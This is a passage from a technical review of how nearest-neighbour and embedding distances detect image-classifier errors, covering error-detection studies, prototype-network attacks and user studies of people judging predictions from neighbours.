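The damage was greatest among the safest predictions and almost disappeared once 9,000 were accepted. Gogulapati suggests, but did not test, that logistic regression handled the most confident predictions badly. The model first divides each signal by its standard deviation, which was 0.074 for confidence, so the step from 0.99 to 0.9999 counts as only 0.13 standard deviations, although it may separate a fairly safe prediction from a very safe one. Two such images can easily differ in distance by a whole standard deviation. When the model adds the signals, random differences in distance can therefore outweigh small but meaningful differences in confidence.

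The method's objective may have made this worse, because logistic regression optimizes probability estimates rather than the ranking of predictions. It was also fitted on a separate set of 1,000 images with only 76 errors.

Distance may still have contained new information despite the lower AUROC. An ideal combination of three signals does at least as well as an ideal combination of two of them, because it can give the third no weight, so the drop shows that this particular model combined the signals badly. The rank correlation between distance and confidence was only about 0.39, so the two were far from interchangeable, but the part of distance that differs from confidence may be mostly noise. This embedding has 512 dimensions and the classifier has ten classes, so at least 502 directions affect the distance without affecting the prediction.

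The combination also led the system to accept fewer predictions than entropy alone. Gogulapati used labelled images to choose a cutoff that would, with 95% confidence, keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%. With 1,000 labelled images, the system accepted 84.8% of the test images using entropy alone, 80.6% using the three-signal combination, and 62.0% using distance. With 250, it still accepted 70.8% using entropy, but neither score that used distance could meet the requirement.

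These results come from one training run of one convolutional network, and Gogulapati did not test a ViT or nearest-neighbour distance. An average can also represent a class poorly when its images form several separate groups, which is less of a problem for nearest neighbours. The experiment is good evidence that adding distance can do harm, but weak evidence about how distance would perform in a ViT.

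### Relative distance in place of absolute distance

The scores so far measure how far an image lies from a class average. Relative distance also accounts for the competing classes. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, compared one relative distance, the trust score, with confidence and Mahalanobis distance on the same convolutional networks. These are the AUROCs for detecting errors, including those for NeighborAgg, their own method for combining neighbours with confidence.

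| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.905 | 0.913 | 0.837 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.759 | 0.599 | 0.557 |
| Relative distance | 0.964 | 0.913 | 0.870 |
| NeighborAgg | 0.964 | 0.915 | 0.875 |

Relative distance did far better than Mahalanobis distance on all three datasets (Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes). It also beat confidence on two and tied on the third. This is the best result for distance in any of these comparisons, but confidence was unusually weak here. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.923 for Gogulapati's network, compared with 0.937 for the convolutional network of Jaeger and colleagues. AUROCs from different classifiers aren't strictly comparable, but relative distance might not have beaten confidence from a better-trained network.

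Results on tabular data support that suspicion. Xiong and colleagues used three kinds of model to classify a dataset of printed-letter measurements, and searched for neighbours in the raw measurements.

| Classifier | Confidence | Relative distance | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
| Small neural network | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.950 |

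Relative distance was far better than confidence for logistic regression, but worse for the other two classifiers. Logistic regression can draw only flat boundaries between classes, and many of its mistakes are ones that a more flexible classifier would avoid. According to the theory, relative distance is best at finding mistakes of this kind. A well-trained ViT is probably more like the other two classifiers, especially if the neighbours come from the same embedding that its classification layer uses.

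NeighborAgg, which combines distances to neighbours with the classifier's probabilities, did better than either alone in all three cases. It finds the K nearest training examples in every class, converts each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d), and combines the similarities with the probabilities using weights learned on a validation set. Because each class has its own weights, the method can use neighbours where they are informative and the classifier elsewhere. On a dataset of satellite measurements, classes with low weights for neighbours tended to have high weights for the classifier's probability (correlation −0.90).

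Distance and confidence can therefore complement each other, and how they are combined matters. Gogulapati's model used one distance with one weight, while NeighborAgg used distances to several neighbours in every class. On images, though, NeighborAgg improved on plain relative distance by at most 0.005, less than the variation between runs on CIFAR-10.

### Neighbour agreement

Neighbour agreement usually gives every neighbour an equal vote, but close ones can count for more. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, use this weighted version:

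support = Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ²/τ) · [label of neighbour i matches the prediction] / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ²/τ)

The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and a smaller τ gives more weight to the closest neighbours. For the invented husky photograph from the first section, with τ = 0.1, "husky" has a support of 0.74. This is higher than its unweighted agreement of 0.60 because the nearest neighbour is a husky. "Malamute" has a support of 0.19.

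Isolation alone doesn't lower support, although Abbasishahkoo and colleagues expect support to be low for isolated images as well as for those with conflicting neighbours. If the photograph moved away from all its neighbours so that every squared distance grew by 0.25, each term in the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor, and support would stay at 0.74. Relative distance would fall from 1.25 to 1.10, and absolute distance would rise from 0.40 to 0.64.

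The experiments used three ResNets, with neighbours taken from each network's own embedding. One score, DATIS, divides the support for the best-supported other class by the support for the predicted class, so high values indicate a likely error. The aim was to find many kinds of error by checking few images, so the researchers grouped similar misclassified images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. The table shows the number of distinct faults found per 100 images when checking the most suspicious 1% of each test set.

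| Score | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | CIFAR-100 (ResNet-152) | ImageNet (ResNet-101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 55 | 65 | 74 |
| DeepGini (1 − Σ pₖ²) | 61 | 68 | 76 |
| DATIS (neighbour support) | 68 | 68 | 75 |
| CAFD (combination) | 75 | 78 | 81 |

Neighbour support was clearly better on CIFAR-10, but on the two harder datasets it was about level with DeepGini, which uses only the classifier's probabilities. When the researchers checked 10% of the CIFAR-100 images, it did worse than both probability scores. These comparisons count the kinds of error each score found, not individual errors, so they don't measure AUROC. Neighbour support was also slower, taking 1,321 seconds to rank ImageNet's 50,000 test images, compared with 105 for softmax confidence.

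CAFD combines its signals by logistic regression, the method that failed for Gogulapati, and beat every individual score on all three datasets. Its inputs include the classifier's probabilities, neighbour support, and a record of which visual concepts had accompanied errors on the training images. An analysis of the learned weights ranked the concepts and neighbour support above the classifier's outputs. The concepts also add new information, so the gain can't be credited to neighbour support alone.

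### Retrieving camera views with DINOv2

*SeeSE3* (Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared absolute and relative distance on DINOv2 features in a retrieval task rather than classification. Given one photograph of a room and a camera movement, such as a step forward and a left turn, a method predicts the embedding of the view after the movement, then retrieves the stored photograph with the nearest embedding. The retrieval succeeds if that photograph was taken from close to the right position and angle.

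The embeddings came from a middle layer of a frozen DINOv2 ViT and then passed through a small network trained to make camera movements easier to read from them. The table shows results for five prediction methods. "Ratio" is the distance to the nearest correct view divided by the distance to the nearest incorrect one, so lower is better.

| Prediction method | Distance to nearest photograph | Ratio | Successful retrievals |
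|---|---|---|---|
| Vector addition | 1.73 | 0.87 | 74.1% |
| MLP-3 (a small network) | 1.22 | 0.94 | 58.1% |
| MLP-2 (a small network) | 1.34 | 1.06 | 47.3% |
| Attention | 1.24 | 1.05 | 42.2% |
| Linear correction | 1.30 | 1.07 | 41.5% |

Ranking the methods by absolute distance would have put the most successful one last, because its predictions were the farthest from any stored photograph. Ranking them by the ratio gave almost exactly the right order, with rank correlations between −0.9 and −1.0 in every repeat.

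The ratio's success is partly built into the task, because the nearest photograph to any query is a correct view exactly when the ratio is below 1. Computing the ratio also requires knowing the right answer, whereas relative distance for a classifier uses only the predicted class. Chen and colleagues compared five methods, not individual right and wrong retrievals, so the result doesn't give an error-detection rate. The failure of absolute distance is more informative, because it shows that even in a ViT's embedding space, being close to stored images didn't mean being close to the right ones.

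### Results by embedding and type of distance

Both tests of error detection in a ViT's own embedding used Mahalanobis distance, and in both it detected errors less well than scores from the classifier's output. The favourable results for relative distance and neighbour agreement come from convolutional networks.

| Study | Classifier | Embedding | Distance type | Test data | Result | Tests a ViT's own embedding? |
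|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | ViT | its own | Mahalanobis | ordinary images, six datasets | average AUROC 0.818; confidence 0.924 | Yes |
| Beigelman and Freiman | ViT-Large | its own, several layers | Mahalanobis, trained | ImageNet | precision-recall area 0.324; entropy 0.577 | Yes |
| Gogulapati | ResNet-18 | its own | distance to average of predicted class | CIFAR-10 | AUROC 0.822; confidence 0.923 | No |
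| Xiong and colleagues | convolutional network | a network embedding | relative distance | CIFAR-10 | AUROC 0.870; confidence 0.837 | No |
| Abbasishahkoo and colleagues | ResNet-101 | its own | weighted neighbour agreement | ImageNet, top 1% | 75 faults per 100 images; confidence 74 | No |
| Chen and colleagues | none (view retrieval) | DINOv2 with a trained adapter | absolute distance and ratio | three indoor scenes | ratio tracked success; absolute distance did not | A ViT embedding, but no classifier |

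## Experiments and cases in which misleading neighbours are close

Among the 5,000 CIFAR-10 predictions that Gogulapati's distance score ranked as safest, 48 were wrong. An average over a test set doesn't show which training images lay near these errors or why. Other studies look at how an image comes to lie near examples that support a wrong answer, which can happen because of a background typical of another class, deliberate manipulation, or a wrong label. Few report distances, so they are better evidence of how misleading neighbours arise than of how often distance fails.

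### A mushroom among the snails

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used a text-to-image model to generate realistic pictures of ImageNet's classes and kept the ones that a classifier got badly wrong. One of their collections holds 9,536 failures of a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet. A second ViT, trained the same way from different starting weights, also failed on 77% of them, so most are not specific to one network.

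For three of these pictures, the researchers found the ten ImageNet training images nearest by cosine distance in the second-to-last layer of a ViT that misclassifies every picture in the collection.

| True class | Prediction | Labels of the ten nearest images | Seen in both the picture and its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| mushroom | snail | all snail | human skin, grass |
| cabbage butterfly | barn spider | barn spider or black and gold garden spider | white net |
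| flagpole | ski | all ski | snow, blue sky |

They also retrieved the ten nearest images of the true class, which lacked these features. For example, none of the nearest mushrooms was in somebody's hand.

Neighbour agreement is ten out of ten for both the mushroom and the flagpole, although both predictions are wrong. Relative distance can't be below 1 for either, because no image of another class is closer than the tenth neighbour. Absolute distance might still have indicated an error, since the snails may have been farther away than the neighbours of a typical correct prediction, but the paper reports no distances.

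The generated pictures differ as a group from ImageNet's photographs, which gives some reason to expect this. Wiles and colleagues measured the difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the averages and spread of two sets of embeddings from a convolutional network. The generated failures scored 53.9 against ImageNet's test images, while ImageNet's training images scored 2.3.

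The researchers concluded that the ViT relied on the backgrounds. This is plausible, but they based it on three pictures and don't explain how they chose them. Ten photographs of snails have much in common besides a hand, and a mushroom's cap can look like a shell. Anyone who searches ten similar pictures for a common feature will usually find one. The comparison with the nearest mushrooms also helps less than it seems to. People may rarely photograph mushrooms in their hands, in which case those neighbours would lack a hand whether or not the hand caused the error. A better test would be to remove only the hand from the picture and check whether the prediction and the neighbours change.

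Wiles and colleagues ran a similar experiment on flies that classifiers mistake for bees. They generated pictures of flies, then added "it is on a flower" to the prompt. The table shows how many pictures per million each network classified as bees.

| Network | Fly | Fly on a flower |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 2 | 228 |
| ViT-B/8 | 2 | 27 |
| ResNet-50 | 14 | 7,200 |

This is much stronger evidence that context can cause errors, though the new prompt may also have changed the fly's size or pose. The error remained very rare in both ViTs. The researchers didn't look up neighbours for these pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether the embeddings of flies on flowers moved closer to those of bees.

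### Invisible changes to images

A ViT's whole-image embedding is only one basis for comparison. ProtoPNet, a convolutional network, compares parts of images. It represents a photograph as a grid of vectors, and each of its prototypes is one such vector from a training image, for example the one covering a bird's head. The similarity between a vector z and a prototype p is

s = log((‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε))

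where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. A score of 1 corresponds to a distance of about 0.58, and a score of 4 to about 0.02. The network takes each prototype's best match anywhere in the grid and computes the class from these scores.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, used CUB's 200 bird species to test whether parts that ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people. In their first experiment, they made invisibly small changes to photographs that the network classified correctly, to try to make a prototype match the wrong part of the bird, such as a head prototype matching the belly.

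The test used 200 correctly classified images and the five best-matching prototypes for each. An attack succeeded if at least one of the five prototypes matched a different place in the image better than its original one after the attack. Attacks succeeded on 99.5% of images with a ResNet-18 inside ProtoPNet and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. This criterion is lenient, but the rates are high enough to show that a tiny distance between parts doesn't guarantee any visible resemblance. The altered images were still correctly classified, so the experiment doesn't test whether distance separates correct from incorrect predictions.

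The second experiment did produce errors. The researchers applied heavy JPEG compression, which leaves faint artefacts, to the training images of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 alone. They then tested the networks on images compressed in the same pattern and on the originals.

| Network inside ProtoPNet | Compressed as in training | Original images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
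| ResNet-18 | 80.19% | 44.75% | 35.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.14% | 46.12% | 36.0 |
| VGG-19 | 81.08% | 49.60% | 31.5 |

Half the species have identical images in both tests, so the whole loss in accuracy comes from the other half. If the two halves have about the same number of test images, accuracy on the species with compressed training images fell by 63 to 72 points. The networks had evidently learned to use the artefacts as a clue to the species. The coloured squares in Angelov and colleagues' bird experiment were a similar clue, but one that people can see.

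In the published examples, removing the compression sharply reduced an image's similarity to its best prototype, and other prototypes often ranked highest instead. The paper shows that a nearly invisible feature can control similarity and cause errors. It doesn't show that the misclassified images were close to the wrong species' prototypes, because it doesn't report how close they were across the test set.

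Neither result transfers directly to whole-image embeddings. ProtoPNet matches a single position, typically in a 7 by 7 grid, so two photographs can share an almost identical part and still have distant whole-image embeddings. If a whole-image embedding were the average of 196 patch vectors, four perfectly matching patches would determine only about 2% of it. Whole-image neighbours can instead mislead when the background matches but the object doesn't.

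### Birds recognised by car parts

*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) applies part matching to vision transformers in a network called ProtoViT. The network builds each prototype from up to four neighbouring patches of a training image. It then finds the best-matching patches in the test image and adds up their cosine similarities, so a perfect match scores 4. The score also depends on the rest of the image, because attention has already mixed information between patches and the network subtracts the class token from each patch vector before matching.

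Ma and colleagues tested how well this design resists small adversarial changes to the image. ProtoViT's similarity scores changed by 2.9% and its accuracy fell by 2.6 points, compared with 23.7% and 8.2 points for ProtoPNet. The places where the prototypes matched moved about as much in both networks, so ProtoViT's explanations could still point to a different part of the bird.

Baniecki and Biecek (*Birds look like cars*, 2025) manipulated the prototypes instead of the test images. With full access to trained ProtoViTs, they replaced the stored bird parts with similar-scoring parts from other photographs, then trained the networks further. One set of replacements came from photographs of 13 bird species outside CUB, and another from photographs of cars. The table gives accuracy on CUB's birds, averaged over five runs.

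| ViT inside ProtoViT | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With car prototypes, the two larger networks lost only 1.5 and 2.5 points. In one prediction of "least auklet", the strongest evidence was a match between the bird's eye and a car's headlight. The match scored 3.23 out of 4, an average cosine similarity of 0.81 per patch.

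The high accuracy is less surprising given that ProtoViT's last layer receives 2,000 similarities for each photograph. These can probably identify a species even if every prototype is a piece of a car, just as distances to three landmarks can fix a position on a map whatever the landmarks are. A close match between part of a photograph and a prototype therefore doesn't mean that they show the same kind of thing. But most of these predictions were correct, and the paper doesn't compare the similarity scores of correct and incorrect ones.

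Baniecki and Biecek also produced wrong predictions with plausible support, using PIP-Net, an existing prototype classifier with embeddings from a convolutional network. The classifier labelled skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. They trained the networks so that a small mark in a corner of the image changed the prediction while the prototypes shown in support stayed much the same. The mark changed 75% to 91% of predictions, depending on the network and dataset, and accuracy on unmarked images fell by 0.1 to 5.3 points. In a second version, which supplied new and misleading evidence for the changed prediction, the mark changed 78% to 97% of predictions.

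This is the nearest example in these studies to a deliberately produced close error, but it required control over the network's training. It might also be detectable, because the first version of the attack keeps the marked image's representation close to that of the unmarked original. The marked image's whole-image neighbours may therefore still have the correct label, in which case low neighbour agreement would reveal the change. The researchers didn't test this.

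PIP-Net has a built-in safeguard that should make the network abstain on unfamiliar images. In tests, networks trained on skin lesions or X-rays treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar, and never abstained as intended on the unrelated images.

### Right about the bird, wrong by the label

Some predictions counted as errors have close neighbours because the prediction is right and the label is wrong. Among ProtoViT's recorded mistakes, Ma and colleagues found a test photograph labelled "summer tanager" that the network had classified as a scarlet tanager. The scarlet tanager prototypes were good matches for the bird, and the label was apparently wrong, because the bird has black wings, which summer tanagers lack.

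While picking random examples for the paper, they noticed two more mislabelled photographs, both in the red-headed woodpecker class. They don't report how many images they checked, so these cases don't show how common mislabelling is. Another of their examples, in which the network classified a slaty-backed gull as the very similar western gull, seems to be a genuine close error.

The pictures Wiles and colleagues generated have a related problem. In a check of 2,000, 3.95% didn't show the requested class. The share is probably higher among the failures, because a classifier that correctly identifies the object in such a picture is counted as wrong.

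Volkov and colleagues compared accuracy on all ImageNet validation images with accuracy on a cleaner subset, which leaves out images whose labels annotators disagreed about. The nine-neighbour vote in SigLIP 2's embeddings was right for 86.61% of all the images and 93.06% of the subset. The researchers warn that these figures aren't directly comparable, because the subset may contain easier images and about 3% of its images have more than one accepted label.

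The figures still give a rough upper limit on the share of recorded errors that are false. The subset holds about 73% of the images, so its errors amount to 0.73 × 6.94%, or 5.1% of the full validation set. The total error rate is 13.4%, so up to 8.3 percentage points, or about three fifths of the recorded errors, come from the 27% of images with disputed labels. Many of these may be real mistakes on difficult images, so the share of false errors could be much lower.

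Wrong labels can also hide errors. Only 32% of the images labelled "polecat" have the correct label, but SigLIP 2 scored 84% on that class with one text description of the classes. Its predictions must therefore have matched wrong labels on at least half of the images.

Mislabelled training images cause a different problem, because they make the prediction itself wrong. Volkov and colleagues found an example by examining classes whose accuracy differed greatly between the training and validation sets. ImageNet has separate classes for bighorn sheep and rams, but the ram class contains both domestic rams and wild bighorns. A test photograph of a bighorn can therefore be very close to other bighorns and still get the label "ram", because those neighbours are labelled "ram" too. A person looking at the neighbours would see the right species despite the wrong prediction.

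The researchers suggest that a larger training set makes this worse, since a given sheep is more likely to resemble a mislabelled one. That depends on how the wrong labels arise. If one bighorn in five were mislabelled at random, the nearest neighbour would be mislabelled one time in five, and adding images would bring it closer without changing that rate. A vote among nine neighbours would almost remove the problem, because five or more would be mislabelled only 2% of the time. But the errors here are probably not random. "Ram" is the ordinary word for a male sheep, so most neighbours of a male bighorn's photograph may be mislabelled, in which case a vote would also give the wrong label.

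Pretraining without labels avoids learning from such mistakes, but it can introduce others. Some methods assume an image's nearest neighbour shows the same thing and train the network to bring the two closer. Lebailly, Stegmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Similarity Bootstrapping for Self-Distillation based Representation Learning*, point out that this can pull an image of a cat towards one of a building while the embedding is still poor. Their method uses neighbours only when the network already places two altered versions of the same image closest together. It improved results on standard tasks, but they didn't examine whether it reduced the number of misleading neighbours around misclassified images.

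### Repairs

Several of these studies tested a remedy, and most of the remedies improved what they were meant to improve.

| Repair | Network | Improvement | Effect on other accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on adversarially altered images (Hoffmann and colleagues) | ProtoPNet with ResNet-18 | successful noise attacks fell from 99.5% to 34.0% | ordinary accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% |
| Randomly compressing half the training images (Hoffmann and colleagues) | ProtoPNet with ResNet-18 | accuracy on original images rose from 44.75% to 76.32% | accuracy on the partly compressed test set fell from 80.19% to 74.70% |
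| Adding generated failures to the training set (Wiles and colleagues) | ViT | accuracy on held-out failures rose from 5.6% to 88.1% | ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.57% to 82.11% |
| Choosing between neighbours and text descriptions (Volkov and colleagues) | SigLIP 2 | ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.55% to 86.90% | accuracy on the cleaner subset rose from 93.04% to 93.40% |

None of these studies tested whether its fix made distance better at identifying errors, and higher accuracy doesn't imply that it did. Adding generated mushrooms to the training set may correct many mushroom errors, but it also gives the remaining errors closer neighbours. Adversarial training lowers accuracy, and lower accuracy alone can raise the AUROC, as Jaeger and colleagues warned.

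Baniecki and Biecek discuss two further defences without testing either. One is concept bottleneck models, which predict named features, such as a black wing, and then use those to predict the class. Because people label these features in the training data, an attacker can't simply replace them with car parts. The other is ProtoPDebug, which lets people correct a network's prototypes.

The cleaner ImageNet subset could be used to test directly how much label errors lower the AUROC. This would require measuring how well distance detects incorrect predictions on the subset, first with the original labels and then with the corrected ones, but Volkov and colleagues report only accuracy.

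## Studies of people judging predictions from neighbours

People who look up an image's nearest neighbours usually see photographs rather than distances, and have to use them to decide whether to believe the prediction. Several experiments have measured how well people do this. Participants see a test image, the classifier's label for it and a few training images, then judge whether the label is correct by answering yes or no to a question such as "Is this a lorikeet?"

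### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A participant who accepts every prediction scores 50% if half of the predictions are wrong, and 85% if the classifier is right 85% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of images, and it can rise just because people have become more trusting. It is safer to report both the share of correct predictions that people accept and the share of wrong predictions that they reject.

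The AUROC of people's yes-or-no answers is the average of the share of correct predictions they accept and the share of wrong predictions they reject, because ties count as half. If they accept 90% of the correct predictions and reject 30% of the wrong ones, the AUROC is 0.60. This allows a rough comparison with numerical scores, although a yes or no doesn't show how sure the person was.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

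Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, tested 161 people on ImageNet photographs and 159 on photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each participant judged 30 predictions from a ResNet-34, a convolutional network. One group saw the image, the predicted label and the softmax confidence. Other groups also saw either a heatmap highlighting parts of the image or the three nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance in the network's last convolutional layer. These neighbours all came from the predicted class, so their labels matched the prediction even when it was wrong.

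Before each question, every participant also saw a definition of the predicted class and three random training images from that class. The experiment therefore measured what the nearest examples add to random ones.

A third of the test images were classified correctly, a third were unaltered but misclassified, and a third were adversarial, meaning slightly altered to make the classifier fail. Across all three kinds, people who saw neighbours were most accurate on ImageNet, at 76.1%, compared with 72.4% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. On dog breeds, seeing neighbours lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. The study's supplement splits the results for unaltered images by whether the classifier was right.

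| Images | Shown with the label | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | confidence | 85.6% | 60.8% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet | confidence and neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 76.3% |
| Dog breeds | confidence | 75.1% | 41.7% | 58.4% |
| Dog breeds | confidence and neighbours | 79.6% | 33.0% | 56.3% |

On ImageNet both figures rose, so the neighbours helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. On dog breeds the neighbours mostly made people accept predictions more often. In one example, the classifier called an Eskimo dog a malamute, and the nearest malamutes looked so similar that a layperson would have had trouble seeing the mistake.

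Whether neighbours appear to hurt accuracy on dog breeds depends on how many of the predictions are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted their results to match how often the ResNet-34 is right or wrong, at different levels of confidence, on ordinary dog photographs. Accuracy was then 82.9% with neighbours and 76.5% with confidence alone, so neighbours appeared to help, although participants' answers were the same. But 82.5% of the predictions are correct under this weighting, so a participant who accepted every prediction would have done about as well as the people with neighbours. The reweighted result is therefore weak evidence that neighbours help people recognise mistakes.

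Some of the judgements counted as wrong may have been correct. Of the ImageNet photographs that the classifier was unsure about and that people shown neighbours got wrong, about 63% had debatable labels. In one case, a photograph and its nearest neighbour clearly showed the same thing but had different class labels.

### Matching parts of birds

The follow-up study, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), tested whether pointing out which parts of the images match helps people judge predictions. For each type of explanation, about 60 people judged predictions on CUB's 200 bird species, and about 60 more did so on ImageNet. Half of the predictions were wrong.

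The simplest neighbour-based classifier took a majority vote among the 20 training images nearest to the test image, by cosine distance in a ResNet-50's embeddings. It showed people up to five neighbours from the winning class. Another classifier, CHM-Corr, took the 50 nearest images and re-ranked them by how well five small patches of the test image matched patches in each. It showed people five images with boxes around the matching patches. The results on birds are below.

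| Classifier | Shown to participants | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no training images with the prediction | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Vote among 20 neighbours | up to five neighbours | about 96% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| CHM-Corr | five neighbours with matching patches | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

(The paper's overall accuracy for the neighbour vote implies the figure of about 96%.)

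People shown the plain neighbours accepted eight percentage points more of the errors than the group without them, but the neighbours may not be the cause. The groups judged different classifiers, which make different mistakes. A vote among neighbours is wrong only when nearby training images support the wrong class, so the ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

A fairer comparison is with a group that saw CHM-Corr's predictions and the same five images without the boxes. This group's accuracy was 65.7%, against 69.7% for people who saw the boxes. With a second patch-matching classifier, the boxes raised accuracy from 64.1% to 67.6%. On birds, then, showing people where to look helped them more than the choice of images did. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, probably because people already know what most of its objects look like.

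Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also calculated the accuracy of a system that accepts the most confident predictions automatically and passes the rest to people. Averaged over four classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 85.8% to 87.9%. On birds, where the people didn't know the species, it stayed at 86.8%.

### Neighbours from the runner-up classes

If all the examples come from the predicted class, a person can't see how well another class would have matched. In *PCNN* (2023, presented at ICLR 2025), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues instead took one neighbour from each of the classifier's five most probable classes, and called these probable-class nearest neighbours. If the classifier labels an elegant tern "Caspian tern", the viewer sees the nearest Caspian tern beside the nearest elegant tern, least tern, Forster's tern and Arctic tern.

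This is roughly a visual form of relative distance, since it shows the best match in the predicted class next to the best matches in other classes. However, the viewer makes the comparison and may focus on a beak or a wing, whereas a distance combines everything in the embedding.

In the user study, 33 people saw five neighbours from the predicted class and 27 saw neighbours from probable classes. (The appendix gives 35 and 25, but the number of recorded answers matches 33 and 27.) All participants were volunteers without expert knowledge of birds. Each judged 30 predictions that a ResNet-50 combined with a second network had made on CUB, drawn from 300 correct and 300 wrong ones.

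| Neighbours shown | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted class | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| One from each of five classes | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

People caught more than twice as many errors when they could see the runner-up classes, but they also rejected more correct predictions. The overall gain of ten points slightly overstates the benefit, because the group shown predicted-class neighbours happened to get more wrong predictions than right ones, and they found the wrong ones harder to judge. With equal numbers of each, the gain would have been about eight points.

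The extra classes made people better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, not just more suspicious. If the first group had changed some of their yes answers to no at random until they rejected 49.3% of the errors, as the group shown the extra classes did, they would have accepted only about 59% of the correct predictions. The group shown the extra classes accepted 80%.

However, the classifier in this study is right on 88.6% of ordinary CUB test images, so errors would be much rarer in normal use than in the experiment. The next table applies the two groups' rates to 1,000 such predictions, about 114 of which would be wrong.

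| Neighbours shown | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted class | 25 | 80 |
| One from each of five classes | 56 | 179 |

Using the probable-class neighbours would catch 31 more errors but also raise 99 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, which may well be true in medicine but probably isn't in sorting holiday photographs.

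The result also seems to hold for dog breeds. The conference presentation *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy* reports that overall accuracy on 120 breeds rose from 63.6% to 69.2%, and that people again caught more errors.

The paper's case against ordinary neighbours contains one mistake. It states that people in the 2022 bird study accepted 81.5% of wrong predictions, but that was their acceptance rate for all predictions, right and wrong. They accepted about 67% of the wrong ones, which is still a lot.

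### Re-ranking predictions with the same neighbours

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues also used these neighbours to correct the classifier automatically. They trained a second network, the comparator, to look at two images and output a number between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to belong to the same class. For each of the classifier's ten most probable classes, the method finds the nearest training image and calculates

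new score = classifier's probability × comparator's score

In the tern example, the classifier gave 0.64 to Caspian tern and 0.31 to elegant tern. The comparator gave 0.33 to the nearest Caspian tern and 0.99 to the nearest elegant tern. The products are 0.21 and 0.31, so the prediction changes to elegant tern, which is correct.

The table shows accuracy before and after re-ranking for three convolutional networks that were first pretrained on ImageNet.

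| Test images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.2% → 71.1% | 62.8% → 74.6% | 63.0% → 74.5% |
| Cars | 86.2% → 88.3% | 83.0% → 86.0% | 89.7% → 91.1% |
| Dogs | 78.8% → 79.6% | 82.6% → 83.6% | 85.8% → 86.3% |

Weaker classifiers generally gained more. A stronger ResNet-50, pretrained on nature photographs, rose from 85.8% to 88.6% on birds.

Re-ranking also raised a ViT-B/16's accuracy on birds from 82.4% to 88.5%. The comparator was built from the stronger ResNet-50 and never trained with the ViT. Much of the gain may therefore come from adding a better network, and the result doesn't show that distances in the ViT's own embedding space could have identified the errors.

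Plain distance did badly at this job. When the researchers replaced the comparator with cosine similarity in the stronger ResNet-50's embeddings, and chose whichever of the ten classes had the most similar neighbour, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 60.2%. The trained comparator choosing alone reached 87.7%. The drop is puzzling, because a vote among 20 neighbours, using the same similarity measure and embeddings, was right for 85.5% of the birds. One neighbour per class may be a poor guide to similar species, but the paper doesn't explain why the two results are so far apart. Whatever the reason, the neighbours that helped people catch errors did not help the classifier when cosine similarity alone decided between them.

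### When farther examples help

In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) drew all the examples from the predicted class but chose typical members instead of the nearest ones. Their classifier was a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits in Kannada, a southern Indian script that the participants presumably couldn't read.

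The method first builds a prototype P for each class, an image whose every pixel is the median over the class's training images. It also finds regions that matter for recognising the class, such as the gap between two strokes, and represents each as a mask Mᵢ. A training image N then gets the score

L = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where ⊙ means that only the pixels inside the mask count. The three images with the lowest scores become the examples. Notice that the test image does not appear in the formula. If the method ranks the whole class, as the paper describes, every digit with the same predicted label gets the same three examples.

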